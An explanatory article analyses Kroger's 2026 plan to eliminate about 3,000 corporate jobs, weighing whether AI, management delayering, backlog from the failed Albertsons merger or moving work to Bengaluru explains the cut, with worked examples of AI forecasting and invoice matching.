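# Kroger's plan to cut 3,000 corporate jobs and the part AI plays in it

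## Kroger and its head office before October 2026

The Kroger Co., founded in 1883 and based in Cincinnati, Ohio, is the largest standalone supermarket chain in the United States. It had sales of $147.6 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 31 January 2026. On 12 October 2026 the company told staff that it would eliminate about 3,000 of its 8,200 corporate roles over three years, and most headlines tied the cut to artificial intelligence. Corporate roles are office jobs outside Kroger's stores, factories and distribution centers. Kroger had already cut such jobs three times in 2025, under two earlier chief executives, and the reasons it gave then are a baseline for judging the later AI explanation.

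### The company and its offices

At the end of January 2026, Kroger had just over 403,000 full- and part-time employees and 2,697 supermarkets in 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. ABC News' *Kroger to lay off 3K corporate employees over 3 years* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses slightly older figures of 409,000 employees and more than 2,700 stores. Many shoppers know the stores by the local brands Kroger kept, such as Ralphs, King Soopers, Smith's, Fred Meyer, Fry's and Harris Teeter. Most of the supermarkets have a pharmacy and well over half have a fuel center. Kroger also owns 33 food plants, mainly dairies and bakeries.

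Most of Kroger's employees work in its stores, where they stock shelves, fill prescriptions, run checkouts and pack online orders. About 350 union contracts cover more than two-thirds of all employees and set their wages, health care and pensions.

Corporate staff do the work that serves all the stores. Buyers and category planners choose which products each department carries and negotiate with suppliers. Pricing staff set shelf prices and promotions, and real estate staff find and develop sites for new stores. Kroger also lists accounting and tax, human resources and labor relations, law and compliance, e-commerce, and the company's own brands among its senior officers' duties. Kroger Technology & Digital, a separate division, employs technology staff.

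For a long time, outsiders did not know how many people worked in Kroger's corporate offices. Kroger declined to disclose the number when it cut office jobs in August 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Kroger Cuts 1,000 Corporate Jobs After Merger Collapse*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting. The October 2026 figure of 8,200 corporate employees is about 2% of the workforce, so a cut that hardly changes Kroger's total headcount can eliminate a large share of its office jobs.

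Two of the three 2025 cuts involved 84.51°, Kroger's data analytics subsidiary, which is also in Cincinnati. Kroger set it up in 2015 with technology and other assets bought from the US arm of Dunnhumby, a data analysis firm that had been Kroger's joint-venture partner until then, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. About 63 million households shop at Kroger in a year, and over 95% of transactions are linked to a loyalty card, so analysts can follow what a household buys over time. 84.51° uses those records to advise Kroger and sells analysis to outside clients such as food manufacturers. It also houses Kroger Precision Marketing, which sells targeted advertising. Kroger calls such businesses "alternative profit", and they brought in $1.5 billion of operating profit in 2025. Kroger used data science heavily, and employed its own specialists, long before it presented an AI strategy.

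### From the Albertsons merger to Greg Foran

In 2022 Kroger proposed to merge with Albertsons, another large supermarket chain, in a deal worth $24.6 billion. It wanted more scale to compete with Walmart and was also under pressure from Amazon and the discounters Aldi and Lidl. The US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a group of states sued to stop the deal, arguing that it would raise prices and, by reducing competition for workers, lower wages. On 10 December 2024 a federal court in Oregon granted the FTC a preliminary injunction. Albertsons then ended the agreement and sued Kroger for a $600 million termination fee and billions more in legal fees and lost shareholder value. Kroger called the claims "baseless". The case went to trial in Delaware on 19 October 2026, a week after the job cuts became public (Silverstein, 2026, *What to expect as Albertsons and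 Kroger square off in court*). The hearing took two weeks and ended without a decision (Oppie, 2026, *Albertsons v. Kroger trial wraps in Delaware, case remains far from over*).

Kroger booked $316 million in costs related to the attempted merger in 2023 and $684 million in 2024, for a total of $1 billion, and a further $161 million for related litigation and settlements in 2025. It had also held off on major cuts while it pursued the deal, Grocery Dive reported, so by early 2025 it had a backlog of decisions about its own organization.

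Kroger was also soon without a permanent chief executive. Rodney McMullen resigned on 3 March 2025 after a board investigation into his personal conduct. He had started at Kroger as a part-time stock clerk in 1978 and had led the company since 2014. Kroger said the conduct was "unrelated to the business" but inconsistent with its ethics policy (Retail TouchPoints, *Kroger CEO McMullen Resigns Following Board Investigation*, 2025). It did not specify what the investigation had found. McMullen forfeited his 2024 bonus (Confino, *Kroger CEO resigns from $150 billion grocery chain over ‘certain personal conduct’*, 2025). The chief financial officer and the chief marketing officer had both left in the year or so before his resignation.

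The board appointed one of its own members, Ron Sargent, as interim chief executive. He had been a Kroger director since 2006 and had run the office-supplies chain Staples from 2002 to 2016. In June 2025 Kroger announced that it would close about 60 stores over 18 months. Later that year Sargent's management reviewed the automated warehouses that Kroger used to pack online orders, decided to close three of them and canceled a fourth. The network had missed its operational and financial targets. Kroger wrote off $2.5 billion, the main reason its operating profit fell from $3.8 billion in 2024 to $1.9 billion in 2025. Kroger presented its AI strategy in September 2026, in the fiscal year after this loss on another form of automation.

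Greg Foran took over on 9 February 2026, and Sargent stayed on as chairman. Foran is the first chief executive Kroger has hired from outside, according to *Kroger Plans to Appoint Ex-Walmart Executive Foran as CEO* (Torres and Kang, 2026). He ran Walmart's US business from 2014 to 2019 and then Air New Zealand until October 2025. At Walmart he focused on cleaner stores, fuller shelves and better fresh produce, and he introduced online ordering with store pickup. When Kroger (2026) announced the appointment, it said comparable sales at Walmart had grown for 20 straight quarters under Foran and credited him with a digital overhaul of the airline. In his first letter to Kroger's shareholders, Foran listed greater efficiency among the things the company still had to work on, along with affordability, better private brands and growth in stores and online, Grocery Dive reported.

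### Three rounds of office cuts in 2025

Kroger made the first round of cuts in the first week of February 2025, while McMullen was still in charge. It eliminated up to 200 positions at three Cincinnati sites: the headquarters, 84.51° and the technology division. A spokesperson gave a vague reason, citing "key priority areas that support our go-to-market strategy". Supermarket News' *Kroger to lay off some 200 corporate employees* (2025) relays a more specific account from the Cincinnati Business Courier, whose unnamed sources inside Kroger said the company was shutting down some projects and giving others a lower priority. They also said the layoffs were unrelated to the failed merger.

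In March Kroger cut roughly 200 more jobs at 84.51°. According to WCPO's *Kroger launches new round of job cuts impacting roughly 200 downtown employees*, staff heard the news as Kroger announced a new e-commerce unit on 11 March under its chief digital officer, Yael Cosset. He also took charge of 84.51° and the other alternative-profit businesses. It is unclear whether the new unit caused the cuts. Kroger again referred to its go-to-market strategy, also mentioned "improved efficiencies", and said the number of eliminated roles was small. The change of chief executive eight days earlier probably had little to do with the cuts, since Sargent had told analysts that the plan for 2025 was "nailed down" before he arrived.

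The third round was far larger. On 26 August 2025 Sargent told staff in a memo that Kroger would cut a "meaningful number" of administrative jobs across the country, and a spokesperson put the number at just under 1,000. No one in stores, factories or distribution centers lost a job. Sargent wrote that managers had spent months looking for ways to simplify the organization and move resources closer to customers, and had stopped projects that did not directly help Kroger "run great stores". The savings would go into lower prices, more hours for store staff and a stronger real estate team to support new stores, according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger laying off less than 1,000 corporate employees*. Severance and related benefits cost Kroger $47 million, or about $47,000 per person.

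Arun Sundaram, an analyst at CFRA Research, told Kanatt and Roy of Reuters that Kroger was resetting its costs now that the merger was no longer going ahead, and that "many decisions were put on hold during the merger process". This is somewhat at odds with what the insiders had said in February, but the two accounts concern different rounds of cuts, and a company can drop projects because they are weak while also catching up on two years of postponed decisions.

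Kroger announced the office cuts to staff in a memo in August 2025, and reporters, including Reuters' own, covered them that day. Later Reuters coverage wrongly dated the cuts to June. In June, Kroger had announced the closure of about 60 stores, and WYSU's *Kroger plans to close 60 stores nationwide* (2025) reports that the company promised to offer all affected staff jobs at other stores. In Kroger's *KR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* in September, management told investors that the company had reduced its administrative team "last month". The annual report assigns the severance charge to the second quarter, which ended on 16 August, so managers had presumably settled the plan shortly before they told staff.

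Kroger did not give AI as a reason for any of the three rounds of layoffs. In mid-2025 Sargent called "accelerating our AI efforts" a natural step for Kroger, in a remark quoted by the business school IMD, and 84.51° was already using AI for personalized offers and advertising. But neither he nor the company's spokespeople connected that work to the layoffs. Some evidence could suggest that AI played a part. Grocery Dive found, based on more than a dozen LinkedIn posts, that a sizable number of the August cuts fell on the technology division, where one might expect AI coding tools to reduce the need for staff first. However, the posts are a small sample, and canceled projects would explain the same pattern.

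The three rounds together removed up to 1,400 office jobs in under seven months, equal to about a sixth of the corporate roles that Kroger had in October 2026. Kroger attributed all three rounds to reorganization, dropped projects and a wish to spend more on stores and prices, which suggests that it can make a large office cut for reasons unrelated to AI. Kroger did not cite AI in 2025, but that does not prove that AI played no part, because companies do not always give their real reasons.

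### Slowing sales

Kroger judges its growth mainly by identical sales, which compare revenue with a year earlier at supermarkets that have operated for five full quarters without expansion or relocation. This rule keeps new stores from inflating the growth rate. Identical sales also include online orders that Kroger delivers in areas where it already has supermarkets.

Kroger usually quotes identical sales without fuel, because changes in gasoline prices can outweigh everything else. In fiscal 2025 its fuel sales fell by 9.3%, largely because gasoline got cheaper. That drop and the sale of a specialty pharmacy business held total sales growth to 0.4%, while identical sales without fuel rose by 2.9%. The measure counts dollars, not items, so higher prices can raise it even when shoppers buy less. That happened in 2025, when customers spent more per item and bought fewer units.

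Kroger (2025) reported that identical sales without fuel grew 3.4% in the second quarter of 2025, the last full quarter before the August layoffs. Growth slowed to 2.4% in the fourth quarter and 1.0% in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, which ended on 15 August, Kroger (2026) reported growth of 0.2%. It also lowered its full-year forecast from 1.0–2.0% to 0.2–0.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q2 2027* (2026), which numbers the fiscal year one higher than Kroger does.

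Part of the slowdown comes from lower drug prices rather than groceries. Kroger's original forecast for 2026 allowed for a drag on growth of 1.3 percentage points from the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Quartr's *Kroger (KR) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. Under that 2022 law, Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, pays less for some prescription drugs, which affects Kroger's 2,250 pharmacies. Adding the full 1.3 points back to second-quarter growth gives about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because the 1.3 points are a forecast for the whole year, but it suggests that growth would have fallen by more than half even without the change in drug prices.

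Adjusted operating profit, which leaves out one-off items and an inventory accounting charge, fell only slightly, from $1,091 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $1,076 million in the second quarter of 2026. Kroger also kept its forecast for full-year adjusted earnings per share and bought back $1.0 billion of its stock during the quarter. With sales almost flat, meeting that forecast depended more on controlling costs, and on side businesses such as advertising, than it had a year before.

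## What the October memo announced

On 12 October 2026, eight weeks after that quarter ended, Greg Foran told Kroger's staff in a memo that the company would cut about 3,000 corporate roles over the next three years. Bloomberg News reported the plan first. Kroger gave the memo to Business Insider and Grocery Dive, and Reuters also saw a copy, so news reports quote different parts of the same text.

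### Foran's two reasons

Foran wrote, "Our company has more layers, more handoffs and more overhead than we need." The layers are the levels of managers between the chief executive and the staff who manage nobody. A handoff is when one team passes a task to another, which takes time and often needs someone to coordinate it. *Kroger will cut 37% of its corporate workforce* (Stan, 2026) sorts Foran's case into two reasons, simplification and technology.

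Foran wanted simplification to bring speed as well as savings. "Simplifying means making faster decisions and deploying more resources where they matter most," he wrote, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Kroger to cut about over a third of employees* (Tilo, 2026). This argument does not depend on AI. Ron Sargent, then chief executive, had made much the same case 14 months earlier, in an August 2025 memo that Kroger sent to Chain Store Age. Both men may have seen the same problem, or this may simply be how companies explain office cuts.

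Technology is the newer reason. In the longest passage that ABC News quotes, Foran wrote that technology "is reshaping what's possible", that work was changing in every industry and that Kroger had to adapt. He then listed three tasks: acquire new capabilities, stop doing the same work twice and examine "where work is best fit to be done". Only the first is plainly about technology, so the passage leaves room for job losses that technology does not cause. Two departments may duplicate work because of how the company grew, and merging them solves that without new software. The last task concerns location, and Kroger's plan includes moving office work to a new center in Bengaluru, India.

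He said Kroger would use the savings to keep investing in its frontline workers and to move resources closer to customers to lower prices. KSL's *Kroger plans to eliminate 3,000 corporate roles, memo shows*, a Reuters story, lists the same two uses, and Tilo adds a better shopping experience. Wells (2026), in *Kroger to cut 3K corporate jobs over the next 3 years*, adds shareholders, quoting Foran's aim to deliver benefits to "our customers, associates [employees] and our shareholders". None of these accounts gives an amount for any of the uses, so they do not show how much of the savings would reach shoppers and how much would become profit.

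Foran presented the cut as a continuation of work already under way. According to Wells, Foran wrote that Kroger had made progress in recent months on prices, the shopping experience and becoming leaner, and the plan builds on goals he set earlier in the year for competing with Costco, Walmart and Amazon. Staff would start to hear which roles were affected "in the coming months". The first layoff notices went out in November.

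### The size of the cut

Kroger told Business Insider that it had 8,200 corporate employees. Cutting 3,000 of those jobs would eliminate about 37% of them and leave about 5,200. The cut would amount to about 0.7% of Kroger's total workforce, which is 403,000 according to its annual report and 409,000 according to the Associated Press.

In its headline for Tilo's article, the trade publication Human Resources Director confused the corporate staff with the whole workforce, writing that Kroger would cut "over a third of employees". A third of all Kroger employees would be more than 130,000 people, around 45 times the real number. The article's first sentence correctly limits the 37% to the corporate workforce.

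It is still a very large cut for the offices. Tilo describes it as one of Kroger's biggest rounds of job cuts on record, and it is about three times the size of the one in August 2025. Adding back the 1,400 or so office jobs that Kroger cut in 2025 gives roughly 9,600 corporate roles at the start of that year, so the plan would leave Kroger with little more than half of that office staff. This estimate is rough because it ignores any hiring in between, and Kroger may not have counted its technology and data staff the same way each time.

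### Eliminating roles and laying people off

The Associated Press reported that Kroger would "lay off 3,000 corporate employees", while Wells and Reuters wrote of cutting jobs or roles. Silverstein (2026), in *Kroger starts corporate job cuts*, reports that a Kroger spokesperson later used the term "corporate headcount reduction". These terms have different meanings, and the difference could affect many people over three years.

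A layoff ends a person's employment because the company no longer wants the job done, or no longer wants it done there. Eliminating a role removes the job itself, which a company can sometimes do without dismissing anyone. For example, Kroger could choose not to replace an accountant who retires, or it could move a planner to an open position elsewhere in the company and eliminate the old one.

If Kroger's corporate staff fell steadily from 8,200 to 5,200 over three years, it would average 6,700. If 5% of the staff resigned or retired each year and Kroger replaced none of them, about 1,000 of the 3,000 jobs would go without a layoff. At 10% a year, it would be about 2,000. These rates are only illustrations, and the real contribution would be smaller because Kroger would need to refill some of the jobs. But a three-year plan gives Kroger much more room to use ordinary departures than a one-day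 cut like the one in August 2025.

"Headcount" usually refers to a net figure, so Kroger could end more than 3,000 existing jobs, create some new ones, and still report a reduction of 3,000. If the remaining 5,200 does not include employees in Bengaluru, some of the 3,000 jobs may move to India.

The phrase "3,000 layoffs" is more precise than anything Kroger is known to have announced. The November notices show that some of the reduction consists of layoffs, but the company has not said how much.

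### From "technology" to "AI"

None of the passages that these outlets quote from the memo contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Foran wrote "technology" each time. He may have named AI in a sentence that nobody quoted, and the Reuters story leaves that possibility open. It begins by reporting that Foran told staff in a memo that Kroger would cut the roles "as the grocer integrates artificial intelligence into its workflow", without making clear whether the AI clause came from him. In the next sentence, which paraphrases the memo more closely, he urges Kroger only to reduce duplicative work and adapt with technology. Reuters most likely added the AI clause itself because of Kroger's AI strategy from the previous month, which the story describes further down. Reporters who had chosen AI as their angle would also have had good reason to quote Foran on it if he had used the word.

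The Associated Press also linked the cuts to AI the next morning. It opened by reporting that Kroger was laying off staff "as it ramps up its use of artificial intelligence", and followed with a quotation from Foran that is entirely about technology. Fox Business made the link in its headline, "Kroger plans to cut 3,000 corporate jobs as grocery giant expands AI use" (Betz, 2026).

Other outlets presented the cuts differently. WVXU, Cincinnati's public radio station, had published *Kroger plans to cut thousands of corporate jobs* (Weingartner, 2026) by 5:19 p.m. on the Monday, with no mention of AI in the headline or summary. Grocery Dive put Foran's remark about layers and overhead directly under its headline. According to Tilo, Bloomberg reported the cuts in the context of slowing growth, stronger competition and persistent inflation.

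Much of the AI framing rests on the word "as", which links two events in time and leaves the reader to infer that one causes the other. KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026) reprints the Associated Press story, but its page title includes "as AI push reshapes how work gets done". That wording is very close to Foran's own sentences about technology reshaping what is possible and the way work gets done, with "AI" in place of "technology". Within a day, the summary of NewsRadio 800 WVHU's *Kroger Plans 3,000 Layoffs Over 3 Years* (2026) was presenting AI as a purpose of the layoffs, which it said Kroger planned "to integrate AI and cut costs". The station tagged that page "ai-assisted", presumably because AI software helped produce it. The framing could also vary within a single article. Stan's headline describes Kroger as leaning on technology, while the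 title that appears when people share the link begins "Kroger AI push".

The journalists had some grounds for this. Kroger had presented its AI strategy only a month earlier, and when its chief executive wrote in October 2026 that technology was changing office work in every industry, the statement was almost certainly meant to include AI. But Kroger had described that strategy as a way to improve the customer experience and "make work easier for associates", and the Associated Press quotes nothing from it about employing fewer of them. In late November, after six weeks of AI headlines, Kroger's spokesperson still referred to technology rather than AI, telling Silverstein that the reduction came from "simplifying operations and better use of technology".

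Kroger may have chosen that wording for at least two reasons. It may mean something wider than AI, including ordinary software and shared systems, or it may prefer a neutral word because replacing office workers with AI is unpopular. The wording fits both explanations, so it does not show how much of the cut is due to AI. The explicit link to AI in the October coverage came from news organizations, in what they added to Foran's quoted words.

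Kroger's share price moved only a little after the news. It was down 1.6% at $61.66 on the morning of Tuesday, 13 October, the first full trading day after the announcement. The drop is slightly surprising because shareholders often welcome cost cuts, but a single stock can easily move that much in a morning for unrelated reasons. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the plan, and it doesn't show what they thought of Kroger's AI.

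### What Foran left open

The accounts of the memo do not identify which departments would lose jobs. The choice of departments would be a clue to the cause, because AI can take over much more of the work in some corporate jobs than in others. Cuts concentrated among middle managers would point to Foran's first reason, while cuts concentrated among staff who process routine documents would fit the second better.

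Foran also did not divide the 3,000 cuts by cause. Stan notes that the memo does not give the number of roles AI will replace. The reports contain no figure for jobs moving abroad either. Foran's closest quoted remark on that subject is about where work is "best fit to be done", which an employee in October could have taken to mean another department, another American city or another country.

The memo also omits the yearly pace. An even spread would mean 1,000 jobs a year until 2029, roughly as many each year as in the August 2025 round. Kroger could make most of the cuts early, which would bring savings sooner but leave less time for ordinary departures to reduce the number of layoffs. If it waits to see whether AI systems can do the work, more of the cuts would have to come late.

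## Kroger's AI systems and the office work they can take over

In the passages of his memo that reporters quoted, Foran wrote that technology was changing how work gets done, but he named no system. The best public guide to which systems he meant is the AI strategy that Kroger (2026) presented on 22 September 2026 at GroceryShop, a grocery industry conference in Las Vegas. Most of the tools in it are for shoppers and store employees. Only a few affect the work of corporate staff, and none of the published descriptions links a tool to a particular office job.

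### The GroceryShop strategy

According to Stan, who cites reporting by Fortune, Kroger has tools that forecast demand and personalize savings, and others that help customers plan meals and fill a cart within a budget. It is also building AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to help store teams prioritize their daily tasks. It offers AI training to more than 400,000 employees.

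That is nearly the whole workforce, so at least 95% of the people who can take the training work outside the corporate offices. The figure also includes people who have been offered the training but haven't taken it. For both reasons, it is weak evidence of how much AI has changed office work.

Kroger wanted the strategy to help customers and employees and to "produce better business outcomes", the Associated Press reported. That phrase could cover a smaller office staff, but it could equally mean higher sales or less spoiled food.

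Kroger has said more about the uses of its AI than about its performance. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Ron Sargent, by then chairman, told investors that Kroger was "already seeing results" from AI. He listed more competitive pricing, faster fulfillment of online orders, tools that help employees work more efficiently, and lower shrink, the industry's word for goods lost to theft, spoilage and mistakes. He gave no figures.

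Without figures, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes Kroger was making. For example, it was sending more online orders through its stores and through delivery companies such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, which shortens delivery times with or without AI. It was also lowering prices. AI may have helped Kroger choose which prices to cut, but a company can make its prices more competitive without AI by accepting a smaller margin.

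### Tools for shoppers

Kroger has given the most detail about its shopping assistant. Google Cloud (2026) announced in January that Kroger would build it on Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a Google product for retailers. A customer can use the assistant to plan a week of dinners and order the ingredients. Yael Cosset, Kroger's chief digital officer, said customers wanted an experience that "adapts to the context of their day" (The Shelby Report, *Kroger Scales Generative AI Strategy with Google Cloud*, 2026).

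Instacart, the grocery delivery company, is another supplier. In Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Sargent said that Instacart's Cart Assistant, which helps customers build baskets and find meal ideas, would arrive on Kroger's website and app in the first quarter of 2026. Chain Store Age quotes Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, as saying that the company is also Kroger's main provider of fulfillment and delivery for online orders.

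These assistants mostly save the customer's own time. Kroger employees didn't write shoppers' lists or find each item on the website for them, so the software doesn't replace anyone in that work. Kroger can still earn money from the assistants. A customer may buy more if the assistant suggests a full meal, and in August 2026 Kroger's advertising business began placing product ads inside the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Kroger Adds 'Product Listing Ads' To AI Shopping Assistant* (2026). The assistant may even create office work, such as selling and managing those ads.

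One part of the Google deal is closer to work that employees do. According to *Kroger Uses Gemini AI To Personalize Grocery Experience* (Gupta, 2026), Kroger planned to use Google's software to analyze calls to its stores and resolve problems faster. If fewer customers need to call twice, the people who answer the phones have less to do. But many of them probably work in the stores, where the October plan does not cut jobs.

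### Tools for store staff

The agents for store teams address a common supermarket problem, deciding which task to do first. A department may have shelves to fill, online orders to pick, old stock to mark down and a spill to clean up, all at the same time. An agent could compare stock records, order deadlines and staffing, and then suggest a sequence for the tasks. Employees would still do all the work themselves.

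Kroger already uses AI to plan shifts. Sargent described a platform that combines current staffing information with automated scheduling so store managers can fill open shifts before a busy weekend or holiday. This takes over part of a manager's planning. Kroger introduced it while adding staff hours in stores to shorten checkout lines, so at that point it was not using the tool to reduce store staffing overall.

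Employees also have Sage, a virtual assistant that Kroger executives discussed at a retail conference in January 2026, Grocery Dive reported. It is probably the assistant that IMD describes as a way to simplify store employees' tasks and persuade more of them to stay. Sage could reduce office work indirectly, because a store employee who gets a correct answer from it about vacation pay does not need to ask the human resources department. Kroger has more than 400,000 employees, so this could spare the department many questions. There are no reports of Kroger claiming this effect.

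### The few tools that reach the offices

Of the publicly described AI tools, demand forecasting and personalized savings most clearly do corporate work, because office staff decide how much of a product to buy and which customers should receive which offers. Even these tools do not simply replace people. For example, no team of marketers could choose coupons by hand for each of Kroger's 63 million households. Analysts at 84.51°, Kroger's data subsidiary, design the rules and models, and software applies them to each household. Better AI can choose better offers without removing any analysts, though it may also let fewer analysts build and maintain the models.

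Kroger's plans for office work are more general. Early in 2026 it moved Milen Mahadevan, the president of 84.51°, into a new post as chief data and AI officer. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that he is to develop AI agents and work with other department heads to add advanced AI to business processes. That term could cover accounting, buying, hiring and much else that corporate staff do.

Kroger also planned to put all its data and AI teams under Mahadevan. Such a merger can eliminate jobs because two teams that maintain similar databases may need only one set of managers and specialists. An analyst who works on AI could therefore lose a job because of the merger, not because AI took over the work.

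Sargent came closest to linking AI with a smaller office staff in December 2025, ten months before the memo. He told investors that Kroger was rethinking how it worked, which included using technology and AI to simplify tasks and "building a more streamlined organization". In the same passage he announced that staff would return to the office five days a week. Management therefore already saw AI as part of an effort to make the organization leaner. On the next earnings call, however, Sargent described the 2025 cut in corporate headcount and the closure of weak stores as hard decisions meant to make Kroger more focused, and he discussed AI separately.

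Chief financial officer David Kennerley made a similar split in explaining Kroger's spending, according to Digital Commerce 360. He said Kroger was "investing aggressively" in technology and AI to improve the customer experience and to raise productivity throughout the company. His examples were a shopping agent for customers and more automation in the supply chain, and he gave none from the corporate offices.

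The published list may leave out AI tools used in those offices. Retailers advertise a shopping assistant because they want customers to use it, but they have little reason to announce new software in the accounts department. Kroger's programmers may use AI to write code, and its lawyers may use it to review contracts, without the company announcing it. The small number of published office tools is therefore only weak evidence that AI will replace few office workers. It is better evidence that the GroceryShop strategy, which reporters used to explain the October cuts, was mainly about something other than automating office work.

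### Forecasting and ordering a product

Grocers disagree about which AI tools deserve money first. Wells (2026), in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?*, contrasts an Albertsons shopping assistant that can turn a vague wish for something spicy into a full basket with an Albertsons tool that helps warehouse workers judge whether pallets of strawberries are good enough to accept. Experts advised retailers to work with technology companies on operational problems in the short term, while preparing to use agents more later. Ordering stock is one such problem where AI can be valuable without replacing many people.

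The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes a common design for ordering software, which may differ from Kroger's.

Suppose a store needs to order strawberry yogurt. The software takes in past sales of that yogurt, the number of tubs in the store and any deliveries on the way. It also factors in things that change demand, such as a planned discount or a holiday, and practical limits, such as the sell-by date and the case size.

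It then predicts how many tubs customers will buy in the period the order has to cover, say 120. Since the prediction will be somewhat wrong, the software adds a safety stock. The size of that reserve depends on the standard deviation of past forecasting errors, a measure of how far they usually spread. If it is 18 tubs and the errors follow a normal bell curve, a reserve of 1.65 × 18, or about 30 tubs, will prevent the yogurt from running out about 95% of the time. If the store has 40 tubs and another 24 are on the way, the calculation is:

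Order = 120 + 30 − 40 − 24 = 86 tubs

With 12 tubs in a case, the software orders eight cases.

Ordinary software has done this arithmetic for decades. AI mainly improves the forecast, because it can find patterns across thousands of products and stores. If it reduces the standard deviation to 12 tubs, the store needs a reserve of only 20 and throws away less yogurt. Most of the saving comes from less waste and fewer lost sales, and the payroll stays the same.

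Some of the saving can still come from office jobs. Inventory analysts check orders that the software flags as unusual, such as a very large order, an order for a new product with no sales history, or one that the supplier cannot deliver. If a better version of the software flagged 400 orders a day instead of 1,000, analysts would have 60% fewer to check. The company could then give each analyst more products or employ fewer analysts.

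The system can fail badly when its records are wrong. Suppose a broken cooler has spoiled 35 of the 40 tubs and nobody has recorded the loss. The software orders too few, the shelf empties and sales drop to zero. Unless someone corrects the stock record, the software may treat those zeros as a drop in demand and order even less next time. An analyst hundreds of miles away may see only poor sales and miss the empty shelf that anyone in the store would notice at once.

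### Matching a supplier's invoice

Accounting work is a better candidate for replacement by AI, because some clerks spend most of their day on one kind of task. This second example is also hypothetical, since none of the AI tools Kroger has publicly described pays suppliers.

Before a retailer pays an invoice, it compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Suppose the retailer ordered 100 cases of soup at $24 each, and the supplier had agreed by email to take $3 off each case during a promotion. Only 96 cases arrived, but the supplier invoiced the retailer for 100 cases at full price, or $2,400.

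An AI agent would read the invoice, find the matching order and delivery record, and notice that four cases are missing. It would then search the correspondence, find the promotional discount, and calculate the right payment as 96 × $21, or $2,016. It would also draft a message to the supplier explaining the $384 difference. Older software can compare quantities and prices when every document uses a standard format. Language models can also read an unusual invoice or an email, which previously took a person.

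A clerk would still approve large payments, handle disputes and confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. The agent might apply a discount from the wrong month or mistake a price per can for a price per case, and could repeat the error across thousands of invoices before anyone noticed. Criminals could also send a convincing invoice with their own account number on it. A careful company would therefore not let the same system both add a supplier and pay it, and would have staff check a sample of the payments it makes alone.

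The share of invoices an AI agent handles exaggerates how much work it saves. For example, clerks might spend five minutes on each of 800 simple invoices a week and 20 minutes on each of 200 difficult ones, which comes to 4,000 minutes for each group. An agent that handled all the simple ones would process 80% of the invoices but save only half the time. If clerks then checked a tenth of its work, at five minutes an invoice, they would spend 400 minutes and reduce the saving to 45%.

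In a team of 20 clerks who only matched invoices, that would still equal nine full-time jobs. A company that automates invoice matching this well could eliminate those jobs without changing its management structure or moving the work abroad.

### Measured gains in office work

Of the studies that measure AI's effect on office work, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) is the closest match to the invoice example. It surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and mid-sized companies. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients in a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work. Companies also finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The study did not assign AI to accountants at random, so some of the difference may be because more productive accountants adopted it sooner.

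*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents with and without it in the same period. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

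The third study, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, covers a wider range of jobs. It was a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Workers chosen at random received an AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks.

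The random assignment makes this last result the most trustworthy of the three as a measure of cause and effect. It is also the smallest gain, perhaps because the tool helped a little with many jobs, whereas the support assistant was built for one. The tools in both experiments drafted or suggested text. They were far weaker than the agents available in late 2026, which can complete long tasks on their own. Kroger's plan also runs until 2029, so these numbers probably understate what AI could do for its offices over that period.

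### From hours saved to jobs removed

Kroger plans to eliminate 3,000 of its 8,200 corporate jobs, more than the measured gains alone would account for. If all 8,200 employees saved two hours of a 40-hour week, the total would equal 410 full-time jobs. If they all produced 15% more per hour and the amount of work stayed the same, Kroger could do without about 1,070 of them. To cover the work of 8,200 people, the remaining 5,200 would each have to do about 58% more.

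Kroger does not need a gain that large, since it can also stop doing some work or move it elsewhere. Even the smaller totals hold only if Kroger can cut payroll for every hour saved, which is rarely possible.

One reason is that the saved hours are spread across many people. Twenty people who each save two hours a week free up 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job, but the company can cut one of their jobs only if the other 19 can take over that person's remaining work. Invoice clerks can do this easily because their work is much the same. A labor lawyer and a real estate planner cannot cover for each other, so saving each of them two hours a week will not eliminate either job.

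People also use the saved time in other ways. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study served more clients, and the office workers in the email experiment worked less in their free time. At Kroger, a buyer who prepares for a negotiation in half the time might negotiate with twice as many suppliers, which could be worth more to the company than the buyer's salary.

Other delays can also limit the gain. Suppose AI lets a planner draft a cereal promotion in an hour instead of a day. The cereal maker still has to agree to fund the discount, the warehouse has to stock enough boxes, and someone has to approve the price. If those steps take two weeks, the promotion starts hardly any sooner, and the planner still spends much of that time talking to the same people.

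A company can also cut more jobs than the hours saved by AI would account for. When software takes over a whole process, it can also remove the need for some coordination. If the invoice team shrinks from 20 clerks to 11, it may need one supervisor instead of two, even though AI does none of the supervising. A company can also cut jobs before AI has saved any time, expecting that it will. If it does not, the remaining staff have to work harder or drop less important tasks.

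## Removing management layers and moving work to Bengaluru

Kroger could also eliminate many office jobs without any AI, by giving each manager a larger team so that it needs fewer managers, and by moving work to a country with lower salaries. Greg Foran named both steps well before his October memo. On 18 June, in Kroger's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he told investors that working more efficiently meant fewer organizational layers, "smarter ways of working", a new Kroger Capability Center and AI across the business. He did not present the other items as depending on AI.

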